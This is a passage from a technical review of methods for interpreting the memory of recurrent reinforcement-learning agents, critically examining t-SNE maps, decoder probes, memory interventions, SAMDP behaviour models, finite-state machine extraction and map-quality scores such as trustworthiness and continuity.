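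The Capture the Flag study lacks the comparison with raw observations. This matters a good deal because much of the information behind the colours on the t-SNE map could come from the current image. The game displays the flag status on the screen, and on indoor maps the red base is red, the blue base is blue, empty rooms are grey and corridors are yellow. Jaderberg and colleagues examined which pixels most affected a neuron that tracked whether an opponent had a flag. While the opponent was carrying the flag, the neuron was sensitive to the opponents in view. After the opponent was tagged and the flag returned, it was sensitive to the on-screen display.

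Facts that the agent cannot currently see make better tests of memory. One example is the goal's location when the agent is in the central corridor of the I-maze. In the Doom task, a researcher could select steps with no items in view and try to decode which items the agent has already gathered. If a flexible decoder fails with the current image features $f_t$ but succeeds with the memory state $h_t$, the agent has retained something from earlier steps.

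### What a decoder's score depends on

Decoding results need a baseline because decoders often succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of decoders in language research, reports that even random features contain a good deal of decodable information. Jaderberg and colleagues included an untrained FTW agent as a baseline.

A powerful decoder may also learn a task that has nothing to do with what the network represents. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced, in which each word gets a consistent but meaningless label. Decoders often do well on these labels because the network's vectors identify the words and the decoder can learn the label for each one. A similar control for agents could give each room in a maze an arbitrary colour. If the decoder predicts the colours as well as it predicts "dangerous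 room", its success at predicting danger may only mean that the memory identifies the room.

The agent's behaviour can also affect a decoder's score, because it determines how often each state appears in the data. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of recurrent agents trained by reward, checked for this by repeating its analysis with data not generated by the agent's policy. The original finding held in 102 of 106 cases, so the uneven data made little difference there. A comparison of two agents, such as FTW and the self-play agent, needs the same check if the test data for each agent come from its own games.

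Decoder scores can also understate what the memory holds. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies a drone with an LSTM memory after something else has briefly taken control of it. A decoder trained on normal flights may do worse on interrupted ones because the information is gone, or because the memory now encodes it differently. To tell these apart, the study trains a separate decoder on the interrupted flights. A researcher who applies old decoders to an agent after further training would need the same check.

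### Why information in memory can be idle

Even perfectly decodable information may have no effect on what the agent does. A recurrent network updates its whole memory at each step, and traces of past images can remain because nothing has removed them. Training discourages useless traces only if they hurt the agent's performance.

The memory may also serve a purpose other than choosing actions. FTW's network also uses its memory to predict future reward and the effects of its actions on the screen, which helps with training. The memory might contain "both flags are stray" because that improves the reward prediction, even if the agent would play the same way without it.

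*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with language models, using control data in which a property such as the tense of a sentence was of no use for the task. Decoders could still recover the property reliably. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) went further with a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Decoders could read many facts about the task from its internal states, so the researchers removed the directions that the decoders relied on. If $v$ is such a direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it with

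$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

Removing a decoder's directions from the network's states makes the decoder give the same reading for every state. On Sudoku and mazes, this changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random directions did, and much less than changing the whole state did.

An agent may still use a fact even if removing the copy a decoder relies on doesn't affect the agent. Suppose its memory contains a noisy copy and a clean copy of the same fact, and the agent uses the noisy one. A decoder will rely mostly on the clean copy because it gives better predictions. Removing the clean copy then has no effect on the agent, which still uses the noisy one.

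### Changing what the agent sees

Some researchers test an agent by changing its observations. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for recurrent Atari agents. The tool ranks memory units to help users find interpretable ones, then lets users alter the network's inputs.

Liu and colleagues moved one object at a time on the football pitch and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate and 700 times the effect of moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen below 5 and 10, respectively. This is good evidence that the agents came to take other players into account. But the measurement used the first step of a game, with the LSTM in a random state, so it does not show whether the agents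 acted on anything they remembered.

### Switching off half of a memory

To test what the memory does, a researcher has to change the memory itself. Jaunet and colleagues did so in a small experiment with a Doom agent that had 512 memory units. The task was easier than the one with four items in a fixed order, since the agent only had to survive by collecting health packs. They ranked the units by total activity, meaning the sum of their absolute values over time, and multiplied the less active half by zero. Each version of the agent played 100 episodes:

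| | Full memory | Most active half |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
| Health packs gathered | 37.56 | 37.88 |
| Poison gathered | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

The agent survived for 2% fewer steps and otherwise did about as well. Jaunet and colleagues hypothesise that at least 256 of its units are not essential.

They did not report how much the results varied between episodes. If the standard deviation was 60 steps, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 steps. The gap of 10 steps could then be due to chance, but the data would also be compatible with a real loss of 25 steps.

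The experiment was also mild, because Jaunet and colleagues switched off the least active units, whose values were generally closest to zero already. Switching off a random half would have shown whether the choice of units mattered. Averages over whole episodes can also hide a unit that is inactive most of the time but essential in a rare emergency.

A unit that is not essential may still be used. If two units carry the same information, the agent can do without either one but not without both. The experiment means that some units that contribute to the map's distances may have little effect on performance, but it does not show which visible groups depend on those units.

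### Adding a different plan to a Sokoban agent's memory

In a targeted intervention, researchers change one piece of information in the agent's memory and predict what the agent will do as a result. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's memory has the same layout as the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

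They first trained linear decoders to predict whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the episode, and from which direction. Decoders given the memory did far better than decoders given the board, so the agent had computed something about its future path that a linear decoder could not find in the board.

Each decoder has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer, such as "never" or "from the left". Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the memory $g_{x,y}$ for selected squares:

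$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time.

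In a second experiment, researchers tried to steer the route along which the agent pushed a box. The steering succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% with random vectors.

The random vectors show that disturbing the memory does not by itself explain the effect, although their success rates varied a lot between the five sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The 200 levels in each experiment were also rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs. The main limitation is that the whole Sokoban board is always visible, so the experiment shows that the agent acts on a plan in its memory, but not that it acts on remembered facts about things it can no longer see.

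### Implanting a memory in a maze agent

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that does depend on remembered facts. The agent moves through randomly generated mazes of 10 by 10 squares and sees only the 3-by-3 area around itself. It plays several episodes in the same maze and keeps its memory between them. It usually searches for about 250 steps before it settles on an efficient path.

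Li and colleagues took memory states from runs in which the agent had already settled, and implanted them at the start of an episode. To find out which part of the memory mattered, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the memory that correlate most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. They then replaced either these directions or all the others with random values:

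| Memory at the start of the episode | Most common time to settle on a path |
|---|---|
| Normal start | About 250 steps |
| Complete implanted state | About 50 steps |
| Path-related directions kept, the others random | About 50 steps |
| Path-related directions random, the others kept | About 250 steps |

The last two rows provide evidence that a map cannot. They show that the agent's head start depends on particular directions in its memory, and that the rest of the implanted state is not enough to produce it.

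Li and colleagues conclude that the other directions are causally irrelevant to this task. This goes a little too far, because they also found that the agent's memory returns to its usual cycle soon after a disturbance. The network may rebuild the randomised directions from the ones that were kept, and then use them. Another useful control would be to implant a settled state from a different maze. If that also shortened the search, the implanted memory might be making the agent stop exploring rather than providing information about where to go.

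A researcher could use the same method to swap states between visible groups, as proposed for the I-maze, but may have to repeat the change at every step. Bush and colleagues did this with the "never" vectors. If someone switched on FTW's "teammate has the flag" neuron for only one step, the agent might correct it from the on-screen display at the next. The lack of an effect would then be weak evidence about whether the agent uses the information.

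### Interventions that leave the question open

An intervention can fail for technical reasons. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model by pushing its internal states in a direction taken from a decoder. The method failed a test the researchers had set in advance to check that it was working, so they called the result uninterpretable. Without that test, they might have reported that the model does not use the information.

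In an exploratory test, they also replaced complete internal states while the model was reasoning in text about several possible answers. They replaced the state just before the model mentioned one candidate with a state from before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

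The state therefore strongly influenced what the model mentioned next but had almost no effect on its final decision. Replacing an agent's memory state might likewise change its next turn in a maze without changing which goal it eventually reaches, so testing whether a region represents a goal requires following the agent long enough to see where it ends up.

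## Models of behaviour computed from t-SNE coordinates

Most of the studies so far used the t-SNE map as an illustration and took their measurements from the original vectors. One research group at the Technion used the map itself as data. They sorted the dots into clusters by their position on the map, counted how often the agent moved from one cluster to another, and presented the result as a model of the agent's behaviour. Any distortion in the map therefore becomes an error in the model.

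Their agents were DQNs playing Atari games, which have no recurrent memory, so the mapped vectors are activations. A DQN digging a tunnel through a wall can't remember starting it, and chooses each move based on the tunnel as it appears on screen. In a recurrent agent, a cluster could also reflect a remembered plan. But the method works on any list of vectors, and the problems below would also arise with memory states.

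### Naming the groups by hand

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded 120,000 game states for each of three games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, along with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then used Barnes-Hut t-SNE to plot each state as a dot. They coloured the dots by quantities common to all the games, such as the network's value estimate (its prediction of future reward), and by hand-written features specific to each game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, these features included the ball's position, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel through the wall. Clicking on a dot showed the game screen for that state.

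In three of the groups on the Breakout map, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side. It stayed in these groups until the tunnel was finished, then moved to groups where the ball was mostly above the bricks. On a three-dimensional version of the map, all the transitions passed through one point. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned an option, which in reinforcement learning means a piece of behaviour with a definite start and end.

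The rules of Breakout explain much of this pattern. Destroyed bricks don't come back while the same wall is standing, so the agent can't return from "tunnel open" to "no tunnel". The ball can't get above the wall until there is a gap. Any player who breaks through would therefore encounter these situations in the same order. The agent's preference for the left side is better evidence of a strategy, and a researcher can measure it without a map by recording which column of bricks opens first in each episode.

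In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Colouring the map showed that the agent never collected more than two divers and never visited the lowest third of the screen. These findings help explain why it scored far below human experts, but they come from the hand-written features, and a simple count would have shown them too.

One discovery did depend on looking at the groups. A bug in the Breakout emulator sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the states where this happened formed their own group with high value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents how the game works as well as what the screen looks like. Nobody had thought to write a feature for the bug, so the map was a useful source of ideas here.

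### From groups to a model

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, acknowledged that the earlier claim about skills had no quantitative evidence behind it. They replaced the manual work with an automatic procedure that produces a Semi-Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP). This is a diagram in which each node is a cluster of game states and each arrow is a "skill" that takes the agent from one cluster to another. The procedure has four steps:

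1. Describe each game state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate, and rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Sort the states into 15 to 25 clusters.
3. For each passage from one cluster to another, estimate from the recording how long it takes, how much reward it brings and how likely it is.
4. Repeat this with different settings and keep the best model.

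For the second step, they adapted k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Their version also considers the $w$ states before and after a state in the same episode, where $w$ is between 1 and 7. State $p$ joins the cluster whose centre $\mu_i$ gives the smallest total

$$\sum_{s=p-w}^{p+w}\|x_s-\mu_i\|^2 = \sum_{s=p-w}^{p+w}\|x_s-\bar{x}_p\|^2 + (2w+1)\,\|\bar{x}_p-\mu_i\|^2$$

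where $\bar{x}_p$ is the average position of the states in this window. The first term on the right is the same for every cluster, so the algorithm simply assigns each state by the average position of its window. This smooths the agent's path before dividing it up.

For the fourth step, they ranked the models by how well their values matched the network's, how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent left a cluster, and how predictable the next cluster was. They chose the settings that came near the top of all four rankings. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor always used 20 clusters and chose only by predictability. They called it a work in progress because most of the quantitative tests were still missing.

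The automatic model of Breakout recovered most of the structure that Zahavy and colleagues had found by hand, including the tunnel. This is only weak confirmation, because both analyses relied on t-SNE coordinates. If t-SNE had split one activity into two groups, both analyses could have wrongly treated them as two stages of a strategy.

### How the map's distortions get into the model

K-means relies on distances and areas, which t-SNE does not preserve. It tends to divide large areas. A long wait can fill a large area of the map, so the model may show several skills while the agent does almost nothing. Two small groups that are adjacent on the map may end up in one cluster even if the network treats them very differently. Baram and colleagues used a perplexity of 30, which is 0.025% of the recording, so t-SNE could easily have broken long continuous phases into pieces.

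The rescaling in the first step also makes the result depend on the map's orientation, which is arbitrary in t-SNE, because each axis is rescaled separately. Suppose a map is twice as long as it is wide. If its long side lies along the horizontal axis, rescaling makes its length and width equal. If the same map is first rotated by 45 degrees, both axes have the same spread, so rescaling leaves it elongated. K-means may then find different clusters, and therefore different skills, in two equally good maps.

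The procedure for making these diagrams removes arrows. The smoothing hides brief crossings between clusters, the program leaves out very short visits, and Baram and colleagues deleted all transitions with a probability below 10%, which alone limits each node to ten outgoing arrows. Both Baram and colleagues and Ben Zrihem and colleagues took the small number of arrows leaving each node as a sign that the clusters are well located in time, but it may partly reflect these removals.

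Baram and colleagues warned that the skills they identified are "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method used" and suggested trying other clustering algorithms. A different algorithm applied to the same coordinates would still inherit the map's errors. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) recommend clustering the original vectors first, then drawing each cluster separately and arranging the drawings so that the distances between clusters are as accurate as possible. Errors in the drawing then can't affect the clusters, though the clusters can still be wrong for other reasons. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids the map by grouping situations in which the agent behaves similarly.

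Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations without t-SNE. They kept t-SNE because it is "fast and gives nice results", and did not publish a comparison.

Zahavy and colleagues also gave an example that shows how much the clusters depend on the vectors. In a small maze, an agent fetches a ball and returns by an overlapping route. Clusters based on its position mix the two journeys. To separate them, Zahavy and colleagues mirrored the coordinates of all states after the agent had reached the ball, so they supplied the crucial distinction themselves. The clusters then matched the skills. A recurrent agent that can't see whether it has reached the ball would have to keep this fact in its memory, and a model of its behaviour would be right only if the map preserved it.

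### Why the values agree

The first test of the model compares two values for each cluster. One is the average of the network's value estimates for the states in the cluster. The other comes from the model. If $r_i$ is the average reward the agent collects between entering cluster $i$ and leaving it, $P_{ij}$ the probability that it goes to cluster $j$ next, $k$ the number of steps this takes, and $\gamma$ the factor by which each step of delay reduces the worth of a reward, then the model's values satisfy

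$$v_i = r_i + \gamma^k \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

The solution is $v = (I-\gamma^k P)^{-1}r$. All three papers print a plus sign instead of the minus, probably by mistake. Zahavy and colleagues report that the two sets of values were very similar and take this as a sign that the model fits the data well.

The agreement is partly built in, because the value estimate is one of the three numbers used to form the clusters. Suppose that all states in a cluster had exactly the same value estimate, $m_i$. DQN's training pushes its estimates towards consistency, so that the estimate now equals the reward over the next $k$ steps plus $\gamma^k$ times the estimate $k$ steps later. If the estimates are consistent for the recorded play, averaging over all the times the agent enters cluster $i$ gives

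$$m_i = r_i + \gamma^k \sum_j P_{ij}\,m_j$$

This is the same equation, and it has only one solution, so the model's values would match the network's perfectly wherever the clusters lie on the map. Real clusters contain a range of values, but including the value estimate in the clustering narrows that range.

A bad match would have meant that the clusters mixed very different situations or that the network's estimates were inconsistent. A good match is much weaker evidence that the clusters correspond to skills. It was also even more likely because the value match was one of the four criteria for choosing the model.

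Another test used the scores of whole episodes, which were not an input to the clustering. For each cluster, Zahavy and colleagues identified the next move that had the highest rating in the model. In most clusters, the agent made this move more often in episodes with higher scores. This is better evidence that the model contains some information about success, though it doesn't show that the agent chooses between the moves in the diagram.

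### Ten thousand random clusterings

Baram and colleagues also built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on any of the four criteria. This rules out chance as the explanation, but random clusters are very easy to beat. If a program assigns each state to one of 20 clusters at random, two consecutive states share a cluster only 5% of the time. The agent then appears to jump to a new cluster at nearly every step, and all the clusters have about the same average value. Almost any method that keeps consecutive states together would do better.

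For example, one could cut every episode into 20 equal stretches of time and call each stretch a cluster. The first stretch always leads to the second, the second to the third, and so on, so the next cluster is perfectly predictable. This is the best possible score on that criterion, but the clusters contain no information about skills. Comparing the SAMDP with this model would show whether the t-SNE clusters add anything beyond the passage of time. Clusters computed from the screens or directly from the 512 activations would also be useful comparisons.

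### The eject test

The most practical test asked whether the model can recognise that an episode is going badly. Zahavy and colleagues built a SAMDP from 100 episodes and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, one from the episodes with the highest scores and one from those with the lowest. They then followed the agent through 60 other episodes. As soon as its transitions were more likely under the low-scoring set, they "ejected", as if to hand control to a human. They compared the average score of the episodes that ran to the end with the average of all 60:

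| Game | All episodes | Episodes without ejection | Gain | Minimum number of ejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% | 16 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% | 11 |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% | 3 |

The average rises because the ejected episodes no longer count. The agent doesn't play any better, although Baram and colleagues describe this as improving its performance. Zahavy and colleagues did not report how many episodes they ejected. The last column gives the smallest number compatible with the averages, given that no episode can score below zero. If they ejected half of the Breakout episodes, those would have averaged 186 points, compared with 400 for the rest.

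The timing of the ejections matters just as much. Ejecting an agent one second before it loses removes a bad episode from the average but gives a human no chance to help. Measuring the benefit of handing over control would require letting a person or another agent finish the ejected episodes and including those scores in the average.

The result for Pacman may also be due to chance. If the scores had a standard deviation of 30% of their average, and a program ejected half of the 60 episodes at random, the average of the remaining 30 would typically differ from the overall average by about 4%. The larger gains in Breakout and Seaquest are more convincing. They suggest that the order in which the agent visits the clusters contains information about how the episode will end.

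But this information may not come from the map. One of the three inputs to the clusters is the value estimate, the network's learned prediction of future reward. A simpler rule might be to eject whenever the value estimate falls well below its usual level at that point in the game. If this worked equally well, the t-SNE coordinates would be unnecessary. Zahavy and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two rules.

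To work on a live agent, the method would also need another way of placing each new state on the map. The features of all the episodes, including the map coordinates, were computed before the 60 test episodes were separated from the rest, so the position of a state in a test episode could depend on what happened later in that episode. This may have had little effect on the results, since t-SNE doesn't use the scores.

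Even a perfect warning system would show only that the clusters help predict the agent's score, not that the agent divides the game into the skills in the diagram.

### A map trained together with the agent

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, wanted to avoid the instability of t-SNE, whose layout changed a lot when they used another seed or half as many states. They also pointed out that Atari scenes are fixed, so groups on a map may reflect only similar pixels. They therefore used four games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. The agents in this setup, like DQN, have no recurrent memory.

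A small added network maps the agent's activations to positions on a plane. It learns to match similarities between pairs of states, much as t-SNE does. Eight movable points on the plane serve as cluster centres, and each state belongs to the nearest one. The network and the centres train together with the agent, whose policy receives the current cluster's number as an additional input.

After training, a given state always has the same position on the map, as it would with a fixed PCA formula, so a different sample can't rearrange the map. The layout may still be inaccurate, and training the whole system again could give a different map.

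Zhang and colleagues described the clusters in words, such as "the agent is touching the carrot below" in the game Jumper. Some screens in this cluster had no carrot, so they erased the carrot from one that did, and the state stayed in the same cluster. They concluded that the cluster depends on the game's radar, which shows the carrot's direction and distance. Editing a screen is a good way to test such a description, but this was a single example and they checked only the cluster, not the agent's next action.

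Fifteen people also watched clips from each cluster and rated, among other things, whether the clips consistently showed the same skill. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. However, the raters had nothing to compare the clusters with, and clips grouped only by the agent's position on the screen might have received similar ratings.

The main weakness is that the module changes the agent it is supposed to explain. Zhang and colleagues set out to learn whether agents group situations by meaning on their own. But the t-SNE map of an ordinary agent showed no clear groups, while the map of an agent with the module showed many. They acknowledge that the joint training makes the clusters denser and also affects the agent's own activations. The two kinds of agent scored about the same, but they may play differently. The clusters therefore describe agents trained with the module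 and may not exist in ordinary ones.

The clusters did not always resemble skills either. In the game FruitBot, a trained agent switched clusters at 11% of steps, compared with 28% for an untrained one. In Ninja the figures were 26.8% and 27.1%, so training made almost no difference. At that rate, the agent stays in a cluster for fewer than four steps on average. Zhang and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters by hand, and report that the method gives chaotic results for agents that play badly.

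### Extracting a machine from the memory

The second alternative was designed for recurrent agents and doesn't need a map. It replaces the agent's continuous memory with a finite set of states, producing a machine that can be written as a table. Koul, Greydanus and Fern introduced it in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They train a small network to compress each memory state into a code of, say, 64 units, each −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the state from that code. A second network does the same for the features of the screen. They insert both networks into the agent, so that it has to play using only the information the codes preserve.

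The agent's score then shows whether the codes have kept enough information. If the score drops, further training can bring the actions closer to those of the original agent. The next step is to run the agent, list all the codes that occur, and record which code follows which. Finally, a standard algorithm merges states that lead to the same behaviour.

They first tested the method on artificial tasks where the smallest correct machine was known, and recovered it in 11 of 12 cases. They then applied it to agents with 32 memory units in six Atari games. The ranges below come from four different code sizes:

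| Game | Original score | Score of the machine | Memory states | Different observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Some of these machines are easy to understand. The one for Freeway always moves up. The one for Bowling has only one kind of observation, so it follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen. In Pong, the observation alone determines the next action, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't need its memory.

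The scores are lower in the last two games because the codes didn't preserve some rare situations. In Breakout, the agent has to press a button to continue after clearing the first wall, but the machine never presses it and runs out of time. Unlike a t-SNE map, the score shows that something is missing.

### The same game without memory or without the screen

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues found the smallest machines hard to interpret, because merging states can combine situations that look completely different to a person. One state in the machine for Ms. Pacman covered screens from the beginning and the end of the game, with and without a ghost nearby. They therefore kept the unmerged machine and shortened only the stretches where each state had just one possible successor. This left the decision points, where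 the next state depends on the screen.

They then removed the decision points one at a time by forcing the machine to always take the most common branch. If the score stayed the same, the decision point was unnecessary. In all seven Atari games tested, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, even in Space Invaders, where one machine had 102. They got the same result with a second, stronger type of recurrent agent. In each case, a fixed list of actions was enough to reach the agent's score without any input from the screen.

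Koul and colleagues had found a machine for Pong that needs the screen but no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that needs memory but not the screen. Both score a perfect 21. These findings appear to contradict each other, but both are possible because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same screens. A machine can therefore choose its next action from either the current screen or the number of steps so far.

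Neither machine therefore shows which of the two the original agent relies on. Danesh and colleagues emphasise that a branch can affect what an agent does without being necessary for its score. One of their Pong agents chose between three routes according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position, which alternated from round to round, but any of the routes would have won the point. A researcher would have to move the ball somewhere new to find out whether the agent would follow it.

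The same caution applies to maps of agents in deterministic games. A group labelled "returning the ball" may contain only one stretch of a memorised sequence. Zahavy and colleagues introduced some variety by letting their agents make a few random moves (about 5%, according to Baram and colleagues), but their Pacman agent still collected the four bonus items in a fixed order and at very specific times.

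The machines become much harder to read when the environment is less predictable. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with random variation, 184 or 230 decision points remained after pruning, depending on the code size. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly produced different states, so there was no compact machine to inspect. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method had failed or the agents had stored many separate sequences.

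Extracted machines can also be used to evaluate performance. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent agent and then build a finite machine that imitates its recorded behaviour. If the environment's rules are fully known, they can calculate the machine's expected reward exactly, which is generally impractical for the original network. This guarantee applies to the machine, so it is useful if the machine replaces the network. The network itself may behave differently in situations the recordings don't cover.

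## Checks to make before a map counts as an explanation

An explanation based on a map can fail if any of the four premises is false. Even if all four hold for the recording, the explanation can still fail if the agent behaves differently in new situations. Researchers should therefore set some episodes aside before drawing the map and use them only for testing, since a pattern found in a recording will usually look convincing in that same recording.

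| Premise | Checks | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The recording represents the agent's conduct | Controls for time, episode and coverage | The groups disappear when neighbours have to come from different episodes |
| 2. The map preserves the relations the reader relies on | Neighbour scores, leave-one-out scores, repeated maps, clustering of the original vectors | The groups change from map to map, or the original vectors show no such groups in new episodes |
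| 3. The names fit the groups | Decoders, comparison with raw observations | Another label fits equally well |
| 4. The agent acts on the difference | Interventions on the memory | Moving the memory towards the other group changes behaviour no more than a random change does |
| Conclusion: the rule holds in general | Prediction in new and changed episodes | The rule predicts no better than a simple baseline |

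The controls for the first premise come first because they determine which memory states go into the map. The second premise needs more t-SNE-specific checks than any other.

### How many neighbours the map keeps

The simplest score is the share of each state's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest on the map. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of state $i$ in the original space and $M_k(i)$ the set on the map, the average over all $n$ states is

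$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |N_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|$$

*How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) describes this score and a common correction, which subtracts the $k/(n-1)$ that randomly placed dots would reach on average. It also criticises the score for treating $k$ as a sharp boundary. With $k = 30$, a neighbour that drops from 1st to 30th place counts as kept, but one that drops from 30th to 31st counts as lost. It is therefore better to report the score for several values of $k$.

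Trustworthiness and continuity take the size of the errors into account. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in memory. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in memory but not on the map. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formulas as

$$T(k) = 1 - c\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in U_k(i)} (r_{ij} - k), \qquad C(k) = 1 - c\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in V_k(i)} (\hat{r}_{ij} - k)$$

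with $c = 2/(nk(2n-3k-1))$. Here $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of state $i$ and $V_k(i)$ the lost ones. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest state to $i$ in memory, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, and $\hat{r}_{ij}$ is the same rank on the map.

Suppose six memory states form three pairs on a line, and a map draws the third pair on top of the first. With $k = 1$, only C and D keep their nearest neighbour:

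| State | Position in memory | Position on map | Nearest in memory | Nearest on map | Memory rank of false neighbour | Map rank of lost neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | E | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | A | E | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | D | D | – | – |
| D | 4 | 4 | C | C | – | – |
| E | 7.5 | 0.45 | F | A | 5 | 3 |
| F | 8.5 | 1.6 | E | B | 4 | 2 |

The map keeps 2 of the 6 nearest neighbours, a share of 0.33, compared with 0.2 expected from random placement. Since $c = 1/24$, trustworthiness is $1 - (3+3+4+3)/24 = 0.46$ and continuity is $1 - (1+2+2+1)/24 = 0.75$. Trustworthiness is lower because the false neighbours are far apart in the original space, while the lost neighbours are still fairly close on the map. A map that tears a cluster apart tends to show the opposite pattern.

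Trustworthiness can be misleadingly high for large recordings. With 10,000 states and $k = 30$, if the 30 dots nearest to every dot are all false neighbours with an average memory rank of 330, the share of neighbours kept is zero but trustworthiness is still 0.97. Randomly placed dots would score about 0.5. A trustworthiness of 0.97 alone therefore doesn't show whether the map keeps any of the nearest neighbours.

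Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, showed that a map can score highly and still misrepresent the data. They trained a neural network to place dots so that a chosen score stayed high, whatever the map looked like. One fake map of handwritten digits had a trustworthiness of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for a genuine map made with Isomap. After further processing, some fakes contained rings or dumbbell shapes that were not in the data. In the talk *What is a good projection*, Telea (2025) compared a t-SNE map with its fake. Trustworthiness fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 and continuity from 0.99 to 0.97. The overlap between a point's neighbours in the data and its neighbours in the map, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, fell from 0.37 to 0.13.

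Nobody is likely to produce such a fake by accident, but the experiments show that these scores can only rule a map out, not confirm it. Machado and colleagues recommend combining eight different scores because no single one reliably exposed the fakes. In their survey of 133 papers, Jeon and colleagues recommend two scores designed for checking claims about clusters. Steadiness measures how well groups on the map hold together in the original data, and cohesiveness measures how well clusters in the data hold together on the map.

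An average trustworthiness score can also hide a badly drawn region. *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating mobile devices from radio signals, gives the score for each point. Colouring an agent's map by this score would show whether the group someone wants to name is in an unreliable region.

### Dots that would jump across a gap

A gap on the map may run through a region where the memory states form a continuum. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* tests for this with a leave-one-out method called LOO-map. It freezes all the dots, adds one new memory state $x$, and finds the position on the map where the new state's dot has the lowest loss:

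$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

The loss $L$ includes only the terms that depend on the new dot. A researcher can change $x$ gradually and follow where the dot would go. A sudden jump means two almost identical memory states would end up far apart.

An **overconfidence-inducing discontinuity**, one of two kinds of jump the paper distinguishes, makes overlapping clusters look separate. In one test, the researchers moved an added point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clouds. Its dot on the map jumped from one group to the other between 47% and 48% of the way.

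A **fracture-inducing discontinuity** produces small, spurious groups on the map, typically when perplexity is low. The loss then has many local minima, and points get stuck in a nearby one.

Each kind has its own score. The perturbation score nudges memory state $x_i$ by a distance $\lambda$ and measures how far its dot would move:

$$\max_{e}\, \|f_i(x_i + \lambda e) - y_i\|$$

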